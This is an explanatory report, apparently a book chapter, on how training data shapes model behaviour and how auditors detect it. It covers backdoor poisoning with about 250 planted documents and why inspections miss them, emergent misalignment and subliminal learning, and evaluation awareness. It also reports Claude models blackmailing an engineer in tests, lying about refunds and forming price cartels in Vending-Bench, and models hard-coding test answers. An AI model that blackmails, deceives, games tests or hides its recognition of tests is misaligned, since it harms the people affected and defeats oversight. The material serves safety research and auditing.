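Developers often remove insults and hate speech from pretraining data for the same reason that they remove dangerous science. But a model may need to see toxic text to learn what to avoid. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small Olmo models, with about 1 billion weights each, on the same clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25 per cent.

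As expected, the models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output before any correction. The researchers then shifted some of the models' activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. After this correction, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none, but the benefit disappeared when the share of 4chan text was too large.

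Li and colleagues think that the toxic text gave the models a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. A model represents many concepts as directions in its activations, and when there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. They measure the overlap for a concept i as

entanglement of i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data had a high value, which fell as the researchers added examples. If toxicity overlaps with, say, medical terms for parts of the body, correcting one will damage the other. The models trained on 4chan text did contain clearer signals of toxicity, which fits this explanation.

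This seems to conflict with the success of filtering dangerous science. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and tendencies. To explain a laboratory technique, a model needs precise facts that only a few documents contain, whereas it can be rude using common words.

Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions but answer others. Models that had not previously been trained on medical tokens refused about twice as many medical questions as unfiltered models, without refusing more of the others. They probably only had to detect unfamiliar words. This method can't identify insults, because the same words also appear in harmless sentences in the training data.

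The evidence on toxic text comes from small models and from correction methods that differ from those used in most commercial assistants. Even so, a deployer should be wary of relying on a developer's statement that its corpus contains very little abuse, because the finished assistant might be more polite or less. The deployer can find out by testing the assistant on the kinds of messages its customers send.

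### Planted text

Data poisoning means planting text in the training data to change how a model behaves. The usual worry is a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a certain phrase, called the trigger, appears in the prompt.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If so, attacking larger models would take impractical amounts of planted text, because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

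At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were too few. The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest, but the extra clean text gave them no noticeable protection. The 250 documents contained roughly 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data. They would make up about 0.000007 per cent of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, though nobody knows whether 250 would be enough at that scale.

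In the Hubble experiments, by contrast, models memorised inserted passages less when they trained on more text. The two results are compatible. All 250 documents taught the same simple rule, which may be easier to learn than the exact words of a passage, and larger models learn from fewer examples.

Producing gibberish is a nuisance but not very dangerous. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the same number would work for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier research found more complex backdoors harder to create. But when Souly and colleagues planted examples in fine-tuning data, the model answered harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of planted examples again mattered most, even when the amount of clean data grew a hundredfold.

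The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the post-training used for commercial models, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The study therefore shows that diluting poisoned documents with clean data is a poor defence, but it does not show that anyone could take control of a commercial assistant with 250 web pages.

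### How much an inspector would have to read

Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents, an attacker planted 250 of them, and an inspector reads some documents chosen at random. The chance that the inspector sees at least one planted document is

P = 1 − (1 − k/N)^n

where k is the number of planted documents, N is the size of the corpus and n is the number the inspector reads. For a 95 per cent chance, n must be about 3 × N/k, which here is 12 million. At a minute each, that would take one person about 100 years of full-time work.

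| What the inspector is looking for | Size of the collection | Random sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 documents | 1 billion | 300,000 |
| 250 documents | 1 billion | 12 million |
| 250 documents | 9.7 billion, as in Olmo 3's web pages after removing duplicates | 116 million |
| 1,008 image links | 5.8 billion, as in LAION-5B | 17 million |

These figures are for an inspector who recognises every planted document on sight. An inspector who missed half of them would have to read twice as many documents.

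Seeing one planted document also doesn't remove the others. A sample of 12 million would contain about three of the 250 on average. An inspector would have to read about 60 per cent of the corpus to find 150 of them and leave only 100, which was too few to work in the experiments.

A spot check of 10,000 documents has a 0.25 per cent chance of including a planted one, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the corpus has not been poisoned. The same check works much better for estimating how much of a corpus is common material, such as spam or pornography.

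### Searching the whole corpus

A program can examine every document, so it can find even rare material if it can recognise it. Exact copies of known items are the easiest to find. In early 2023, LAION computed fingerprints of its images so that attackers couldn't secretly replace the pictures behind the links, and it later used the same fingerprints to find abuse images. To find material on a particular subject, a developer can combine keywords with a classifier, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Their filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors. An inspector who already has one bad item can search for similar ones, which is how Thiel's team reached a rate of one match in 22.

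Such searches produce many false alarms, but this matters less to a developer than to an investigator. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of the 250 planted documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 225 planted documents and about a million harmless ones. An investigator would learn very little from this about whether an attack had taken place. But a developer could delete everything flagged, losing only 0.1 per cent of the corpus and leaving 25 planted documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments.

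The weak point is the assumption that the classifier catches 90 per cent. Gibberish is easy to find because a language model gives it a very low probability, but an attacker with a subtler aim would write text that looks normal. Souly and colleagues cite a method in which the training text never shows the planted behaviour, so a filter would have nothing obvious to look for. LAION's original filters were also targeted, but they missed the abuse images partly because LAION hadn't asked child protection organisations what to look for.

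Anthropic argues that defenders still have some advantage, because an attacker has to choose the planted text first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. A deployer without the data can inspect only the model, where hidden behaviour is difficult to find.

The deployer can still limit what a backdoor could do. In the insurance company's post room, a trigger could at worst send a letter to the wrong department. If the same model also approved claims, a trigger could cost the company money, so a person or a separate program would need to check the payments.

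## Unwanted behaviour learned from data that looks harmless

Developers sometimes accidentally change a model's behaviour in ways an attacker might try to by planting text in its corpus, even though they chose the training data for a good reason. Filters for dangerous text do little to prevent this, because the data looks harmless.

### What counts as a side effect

A side effect of a dataset is an unintended change in a model's behaviour that lies outside the subject of the data. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on old discharge letters so that it writes better ones. A side effect would be that the model also starts to agree with whatever users say about politics.

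Side effects differ from memorisation in that their source may not show up in a search of the training data. A search of the hospital's letters would find a patient's address that the model recites, but it might find no flattery even if training on those letters made the model flatter people. Side effects are also harder to predict than the ordinary results of bad data. Anyone who looked at a dataset of insults could predict that a model trained on it would insult people.

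Measuring a side effect requires a comparison between two models:

side effect = rate of the behaviour after training with the dataset − rate after similar training without it

The rate after training on ordinary data matters because almost any further training changes a model somewhat. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to favour New York City, the share of answers naming the city fell from 75.8 to 3.4 per cent. Training on ordinary data instead lowered it to 0.8 per cent. The New York data therefore left the share 2.6 points higher than ordinary data did, although a comparison with the original model alone would suggest that the data had backfired.

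### Narrow training with broad effects

In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. This is called emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it acts against its developers' intentions. In another experiment, training on outdated bird names made a model act as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the few dozen examples that researchers had built by hand or found by chance.

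One explanation is that a pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer. Training it on outdated bird names could change only what it calls birds, or it could make the model write more like a Victorian naturalist in general, which would fit the training examples just as well. Similarly, training on insecure code might make a model more like the sort of person who would hand over such code without a warning. Other researchers think these effects come from ordinary learning from data, or from the way a model represents concepts internally. Ye and colleagues point out that each theory implies a way to predict side effects, but that there have been too few examples to test the predictions.

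Training on code may make a model less safe even when the code is secure. Before any further training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75 per cent of a set of hostile prompts. Wang and colleagues found that training on insecure code raised this to 45.4 per cent, and training on secure code raised it to 47.85 per cent. The gap between the two is small and could be due to chance, but removing the insecure code would apparently not have helped the developer. Training on ordinary instructions with no harmful content and no mention of safety raised the rate to 44.85 per cent. These tests only used hostile prompts, so they don't contradict the finding that training on insecure code can make a model behave badly in ordinary conversation.

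### Traits that pass between related models

A dataset can also carry a trait unrelated to its subject. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues had a "teacher" model that preferred owls write number sequences, and a "student" model trained on them came to prefer owls too. They call this subliminal learning. More seriously, a teacher model could also pass on broad misalignment this way.

As noted earlier, the effect depends on the two models having started from the same or a very similar model. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and a small change d to the weights makes the teacher favour owls. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table showing how much each output responds to a small change in each weight. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's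 will change the student's weights by

s = η × Jᵀ(Jd)

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

s · d = η × |Jd|²

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student's weights against the direction of the teacher's change and usually moves them towards it, even if the prompt only asks for numbers. If the student and teacher started from different weights, their outputs would differ for many other reasons, and the result would no longer hold.

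The calculation greatly simplifies real training, which takes many steps and trains the student only on the numbers the teacher produced, not on its full probabilities. Even if the student moves towards the teacher's weights overall, it won't necessarily pick up the preference for owls. According to Nature Asia, the researchers consider the mechanism unclear. They also acknowledge that most of the traits they tested, such as favourite animals and trees, were very simple. Ye and colleagues later found that methods based on subliminal learning worked better for preferences than for more open-ended behaviour.

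Testing the model that wrote the data, as advised earlier, matters most when a company fine-tunes a model on text written by another version of the same model, because the behaviour passes only between related models.

### Stories about AI

Pretraining data contains much writing about AI, including science fiction in which machines turn on people. Developers have started to ask whether models learn from this writing how an AI is supposed to act.

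In 2025, Anthropic published tests that put models in invented dilemmas. In one, a model facing shutdown had read company emails about an engineer's affair and could use them to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96 per cent of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of later research into the cause.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the full account of that research, considers two main kinds of explanation. Post-training might have encouraged this behaviour by mistake. Or post-training might have had a gap, because nearly all of Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted of chats without tools such as an email account. In an unfamiliar situation, the model might then have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining.

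They favour the second explanation. A smaller model misbehaved less after they ran reinforcement learning on it, which suggests that the rewards weren't the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the model was continuing a dramatic story about some other AI and had partly stopped acting as the character Anthropic had trained.

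The team then tried to change the expectations the model had learned in pretraining. They generated stories in which an AI behaves well, none specifically about blackmail or similar dilemmas. A base model trained on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chats misbehaved less than one trained only on the chats. A larger collection, which also included documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act), cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In related experiments with such documents, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

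Kutasov and colleagues think the model most likely got its original expectations from science fiction, but this experiment can't show that, because they added good stories without removing any bad ones. They also don't know which features of the stories mattered.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI and any hostile portrayals of intelligent machines and other non-human beings, which removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. For two others, they kept all the web text and added invented documents, making up about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the bad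 one.

| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices in scenarios the added documents covered | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time. The documents about badly behaved AI only brought the model to about that level, and they made no difference in the other scenarios. This is weak evidence that such stories do harm. The drop after filtering is better evidence, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the results don't show which part of the removed text was responsible. The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios they didn't cover.

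The team then gave all four models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on unaltered web text still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good examples. The model given extra documents about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on unaltered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct, much as some exposure to 4chan made toxicity easier to correct. But adding the bad documents in other ways did cause lasting harm.

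A developer couldn't predict how the finished assistant would behave by counting the stories about evil robots in the training corpus. In this experiment, more such stories led to a worse score before post-training but a better one afterwards.

### The business training of Claude Opus 4.7

Researchers trained the models in these experiments for the purpose, but Anthropic has reported a side effect of training in a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Some of that model's training focused on business skills and on resisting other AI systems that try to cheat or manipulate it. In the *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says it found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It left the training out of Opus 4.8.

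Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had seen such dishonesty in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how recent Claude models, including Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic doesn't say whether Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had the same training as Opus 4.7, so that training may be only part of the explanation.

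Anthropic doesn't say when it discovered the effect. It published the system card on 28 May 2026, about six weeks after it released Opus 4.7, and it presumably would not have kept the training in that model if it had known about the effect in time. It also doesn't say how it found the effect, only that it monitors and investigates how different training environments affect alignment. According to Kutasov and colleagues, when Anthropic's staff suspect that an environment is causing a problem, they usually train with and without it and compare the results.

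An environment is a set of tasks plus a way of scoring the model's attempts. If the business training worked like this, every task description could have been harmless while the scoring rewarded a profitable lie to a supplier. An inspector would then have had to study the scoring and the model's attempts as well as the text Anthropic had collected. But Anthropic hasn't published enough to show whether this happened.

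Anthropic had designed or chosen this training, had full access to it and could test the model as much as it liked, but it still failed to foresee the effect, or at least to act on it before release. An outsider given the same files would probably have done no better by reading them.

Removing the training also had a cost. In Vending-Bench, each model starts with $500, and its score is its final balance.

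| Model | Final balance at "Max" reasoning effort | Final balance at "High" reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Anthropic attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

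The table probably exaggerates the cost, since the two models differed in other ways. At the Max setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that this filled its working memory, forcing it to summarise and discard its earlier notes more often. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty and, in a competitive version of the test, charged too much for Coke, neither of which has much to do with scams. Its balance was 27 per cent lower than Opus 4.7's at the High setting and 73 per cent lower at Max.

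Security may have suffered too. Without extra safeguards, when attackers hid instructions in material that the models saw while operating a computer, 7.14 per cent of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.46 per cent against Opus 4.7. Practice against adversarial agents might have helped Opus 4.7 resist these attacks, but Anthropic doesn't make that connection. Opus 4.8 was better at resisting attacks through web pages, although testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7.

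Andon Labs found some price-fixing but no deception in Opus 4.8. Later models showed more of the old behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5, tested in June, a step back towards the earlier models. In August, Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It isn't clear what caused either result. In September, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour, and that it was still hard to identify the most concerning behaviour reliably before release.

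### Can people spot these datasets?

To study the problem on a larger scale, Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find 6,575 small datasets with side effects. Each has about 150 questions and answers and causes a model trained on it to show one of eight chosen behaviours, such as threatening the user, resisting shutdown or acting as if it were the nineteenth century.

They judged the datasets in three ways. To check for the side effect, they fine-tuned a small model on each dataset and had a stronger model score its answers to 75 to 96 test prompts. The behaviour had to appear more often than chance variation in the original model could plausibly explain. To judge how natural a dataset looked, they had a model compare pairs of datasets and pick the one more like real post-training data, then converted the results into chess-style ratings. To judge how surprising the side effect was,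 they had three models read the dataset and choose from the list of eight behaviours. They counted the effect as more surprising when more of the models chose wrongly.

Datasets had to pass only the first test to enter the final collection, so many of the 6,575 are not especially surprising. All three models missed the intended behaviour for 20 per cent of the collection, or about 1,300 datasets. One of these datasets consists of everyday questions and answers that have nothing to do with distress. A model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

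The team then showed 64 of the datasets to 25 machine learning researchers. Each researcher read eight of them, plus an easy one as an attention check, and guessed which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. Ye and colleagues excluded the four researchers who missed the easy one, which left 168 guesses. Many datasets caused several of the behaviours, so the main score counts any of these as correct. A stricter score counts only the behaviour that the search targeted.

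| | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always answering "resisting shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did slightly better than random guessing, but worse than if they had always answered that the model would resist shutdown. That was the right answer for two thirds of the datasets, which they had no way of knowing. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour, which accounts for part of its 86 per cent. Its 57 per cent on the stricter score is therefore better evidence that a model can detect something in the data that people miss.

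The researchers also knew that every dataset had a side effect and that it was one of eight, which a developer wouldn't know. When a model had no list to choose from and could make four guesses about each dataset, none of its guesses was close to the intended behaviour for 19 per cent of the datasets. The results look promising for automatic screening, but the study doesn't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm about data with no side effect, which a developer checking thousands of ordinary datasets would need to know.

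When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on the datasets, 72 per cent of the datasets had the same side effect on all five. Side effects that were harder to predict were less consistent. The share was 84 per cent for datasets whose effects the three models had predicted, but 53 per cent for those whose effects none of them had predicted.

The collection shows that there are many harmless-looking datasets with side effects, but not how common they are among the datasets developers use, since a search can find thousands of examples even if they are rare. The side effects were also often modest, and some didn't reappear when the team trained the same model on the same data again.

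### Predicting the effect before training

The method that Wang and colleagues used to predict side effects, described earlier, comes down to one addition:

new activations = original activations + α × average activations for the training examples

The number α sets how strongly the data influences the answer. The method underestimated the effect of the Reagan data, predicting 22 per cent when the true figure was 98.4 per cent, and it predicted a rise for New York City when the rate fell. The second error probably arose because any further training reduced the preference for New York, and the method involves no training.

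The predictions also depend heavily on α. The researchers picked the best value afterwards, which a developer who didn't already know the answer couldn't do. Using the average of just four Reagan examples, the method predicted 15.6 per cent when α was 1, 17.6 per cent when it was 2 and zero when it was 3, at which point the model produced repetitive nonsense.

In the tests with hostile prompts, the method correctly predicted that all four datasets would make the model less safe, but it ranked them badly. It predicted the most unsafe answers (52.1 per cent) after training on instructions that never mentioned safety, and only 45.05 per cent after training on secure code, which actually did the most harm. A developer who used these predictions to remove the most harmful dataset would have removed the wrong one.

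For the panda data, the method took about seven and a half minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning the model took 42 minutes. A company with a few thousand examples would get a more reliable answer by taking the extra half hour to train the model and test it. Prediction would be much more useful before pretraining, since each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 GPU-hours. But Wang and colleagues tested their method only on fine-tuning, with datasets containing only biased examples, and they expect mixed data to be harder.

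### Knowing the contents and knowing the effects

Someone who knows the contents of a dataset can say whether it includes a certain page, how many copies there are and what share of the text is about AI. To predict the dataset's effects, they would also need to know which model will train on it, what other training that model will have and what people will ask it to do. For example, number sequences that change a related model can have no effect on an unrelated one. Documents about badly behaved AI can make a model behave worse before post-training but better after it.

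A datasheet therefore can't give a final account of a dataset's effects, though it could list the effects measured on particular models. Such a list would have helped a developer considering reusing Anthropic's business training, even if the datasheet didn't describe what the tasks contained.

The hospital with the discharge letters is in a similar position to Anthropic. It owns every letter and could have staff read them all, but it would still need to test the model before and after fine-tuning, including on subjects unrelated to the letters. These tests have to be fairly large. Suppose the model gives dishonest answers to 1 per cent of prompts before fine-tuning and 2 per cent afterwards. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the hospital would need about 1,800 prompts for each version of the model.

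It would need further prompts to test for flattery, unsafe medical advice and anything else it was worried about, and it could still miss a change that nobody had thought to test for. It should keep the original model so that it can switch back if staff notice something odd. If the model only drafts letters that a doctor checks, a new opinion about politics will do little harm, but if the model starts to hide its mistakes, they could still reach a patient.

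## Auditing a finished model for what its data taught it

How much an auditor can learn about behaviour that came from the training data depends on what the auditor can use: the model's answers, its activations, an earlier version of its weights, or the data itself. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters can compare the model before and after fine-tuning, but a company that buys access to a finished model has no earlier version and usually no training data.

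### Questioning the model

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs picks a worrying behaviour, invents situations in which it might appear, reads the answers and follows up on anything odd. Language models now do much of this work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditing agents that test whether a model will misbehave by changing the task after each attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and making up replacement records without telling the user.

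A chat model normally writes only the assistant's side of a conversation, but an auditor who controls the exact format of the prompt can supply the first words of its answer, have it write the user's next message, or drop the chat format and have it continue a plain document. The resulting text may resemble the training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained one model to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to treat everyone else normally. When an auditing agent had this model write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism.

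### When a model recognises a test

Questioning a model shows only how it behaves under questioning, and current models often recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. The model correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. An auditor who searched its answers for remarks about being tested would probably miss most cases in which it recognised a test.

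Anthropic also looks in the activations for signs that a model recognises a test. According to a judging model, recognising a test shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of automated audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic doesn't say in which direction the choices changed, or by how much.

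OpenAI's researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although the obvious fear is that models behave better when they recognise a test. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

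The models' understanding of the test's aim seems to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when it identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as an attack. The researchers matched the test cases to real ones only roughly. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI thinks the test still helps compare models, even though it gives the wrong failure rate.

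The problem is likely to grow, because stronger models are better at spotting invented data and obstacles that look deliberate. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties people rely on to catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

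This strengthens the case for looking at training data, since a corpus search returns the same documents whether or not the model recognises a test. It is also a reason to check a model's real work. A hospital that samples the letters its staff request doesn't have to invent a realistic patient.

### Reading the activations

An auditor with the weights can also study the activations. A single activation vector contains thousands of numbers, and none of them means much alone. One common tool, a sparse autoencoder, is a small network that rewrites the vector as a sum of directions:

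activations ≈ c₁ × d₁ + c₂ × d₂ + … + cₖ × dₖ

Here each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each c measures how active that feature is. The network learns to keep nearly all the c values at zero, so only a few features are active for any token. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. The auditor then runs ordinary prompts through the model, lists the active features and asks the model about any that seem out of place.

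Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that criticised AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. An agent that could only chat with the model found this bias in one of 16 attempts. When given a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the bias in eight of 16. With either of two tools that worked only with the model's text, it found the bias in 15 of 16.

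Features can also mislead, because an active feature shows that the model represents a subject, and a good model will represent regulation when someone asks about it. Another tool, steering, adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it answers. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating those faults.

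### Comparing two versions of a model

If the auditor has the model from before and after some stage of training, the simplest comparison is to subtract one set of weights from the other. For a model with 7 billion weights, this gives 7 billion small differences. They show where training changed the model, but nobody can tell from reading them what the model learned.

It is more informative to run the same text through both versions and subtract the activations:

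change = activations after training − activations before training

The auditor can then look for texts or concepts that match the direction of the change. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work by Minder and colleagues, in which an AI agent used such differences to infer the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. But the models in that work had trained on one narrow subject. Broad training changes many things at once, so the traces of any one dataset should be harder to pick out.

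The method suits a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model, because the company has the model from both before and after fine-tuning. The method doesn't work for pretraining. The weights start out as random numbers, so the difference between the model before and after pretraining is everything the model knows.

### Reconstructing the data

An auditor cannot recover all of a model's training data from its weights, because the weights are much smaller than the text. Even if compression could shrink the smaller Olmo 3 model's pretraining text to a tenth of its size, the weights could hold only about 0.6 per cent of it.

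Extraction recovers some passages, but nobody can tell from them what else was in the corpus.

The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, gives a different kind of clue. Developers usually build one by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joining the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text. The order of the joins therefore contains information about the sample. Suppose the pair "th" appears 30 times per 1,000 characters in English and twice in French, while "ou" appears 8 times in English and 20 times in French. If the tokenizer joined "th" first, and x is the share of English in a sample of the two languages, then

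30x + 2(1 − x) ≥ 8x + 20(1 − x)

which means that x is at least 0.45. Each later join adds further limits of this kind, and together they can narrow the shares of many languages and of computer code.

If a developer publishes its tokenizer, an outsider can estimate the proportions of different kinds of text in the sample used to build it, without needing the model's weights. That sample may differ from the training corpus, and some developers reuse another company's tokenizer. A Danish hospital might learn that a model was trained on little Danish, which is useful, but not whether it was trained on a particular patient's records.

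### AuditBench

Researchers need models with known faults to find out which auditing tools work. AuditBench has 56 such models, made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Asking the models about these behaviours rarely reveals them.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it had one other tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with every tool.

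| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many openings of plain documents for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that set up many conversations in which the model wrote the user's message | 53.2% |
| A helper that started the model's answers in many different ways | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
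| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't need access to activations, though some companies that sell access to closed models don't allow the prompt formats these tools use. Most of the improvement came from the helper. When the agent had to write its own openings, starts or setups, it did no better than with chat alone, and it never used the document tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

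The agents also found a behaviour much more easily when the researchers had planted it through documents rather than conversations. The researchers trained half the models on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour, and the other half on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated it. With the document tool, the agents succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on the document-trained models, probably because a model trained on such documents writes similar ones when given a plain opening.

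The average success rate across the tools ranged from 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Models in the hardest group had been trained on conversations and were more resistant to admitting the behaviour. For that group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone, and most lowered it.

Agents also failed when they had relevant evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, might have made the connection.

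At these rates, a clean audit may prove little. Suppose one model in five has a hidden behaviour and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58 per cent of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one from 20 to 9.5 per cent. If it finds 22.2 per cent, the chance falls only to 16.3 per cent.

Real audits raise false alarms, but AuditBench doesn't measure them, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent wasn't penalised for wrong guesses. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in a smaller trial of Anthropic's audit methods. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the three sabotage models had not been trained to hide what they did, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

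None of the tools in AuditBench searched the training data, so it can't show how much the data would have helped.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams, who were not told the objective, to investigate it. Three teams found the objective.

The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Part of the training data consisted of invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of these programs, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or to recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to exploit such biases, whether or not this helped the user. It also exploited some biases that the documents described but the later training left out.

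A score of three out of four doesn't alone show what the training data contributed, since a team might also succeed by questioning the model or reading its activations. People can't replay the game once they know the answer, but researchers can run many AI agents from the same starting point and measure whether a tool raises their success rate.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports such replays. A single agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools (which read activations) found the objective 13 per cent of the time. Agents tended to fix on their first idea, but when Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a semantic search of the training data, which finds documents by meaning rather than exact words, were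 key to winning.

This is the most direct evidence here that training data helps an auditor, and it supports premise 3 of the argument that safe deployment requires knowing the data. But searching the data was unusually likely to work in this game, because the data contained documents that described the biases in plain English. An auditor who noticed chocolate in a savoury recipe could search for chocolate and find the explanation. Searching the Reagan examples or the owl model's number sequences would not have turned up such an explanation. Anthropic also developed its agents on the same game, so they may succeed less often on other models.

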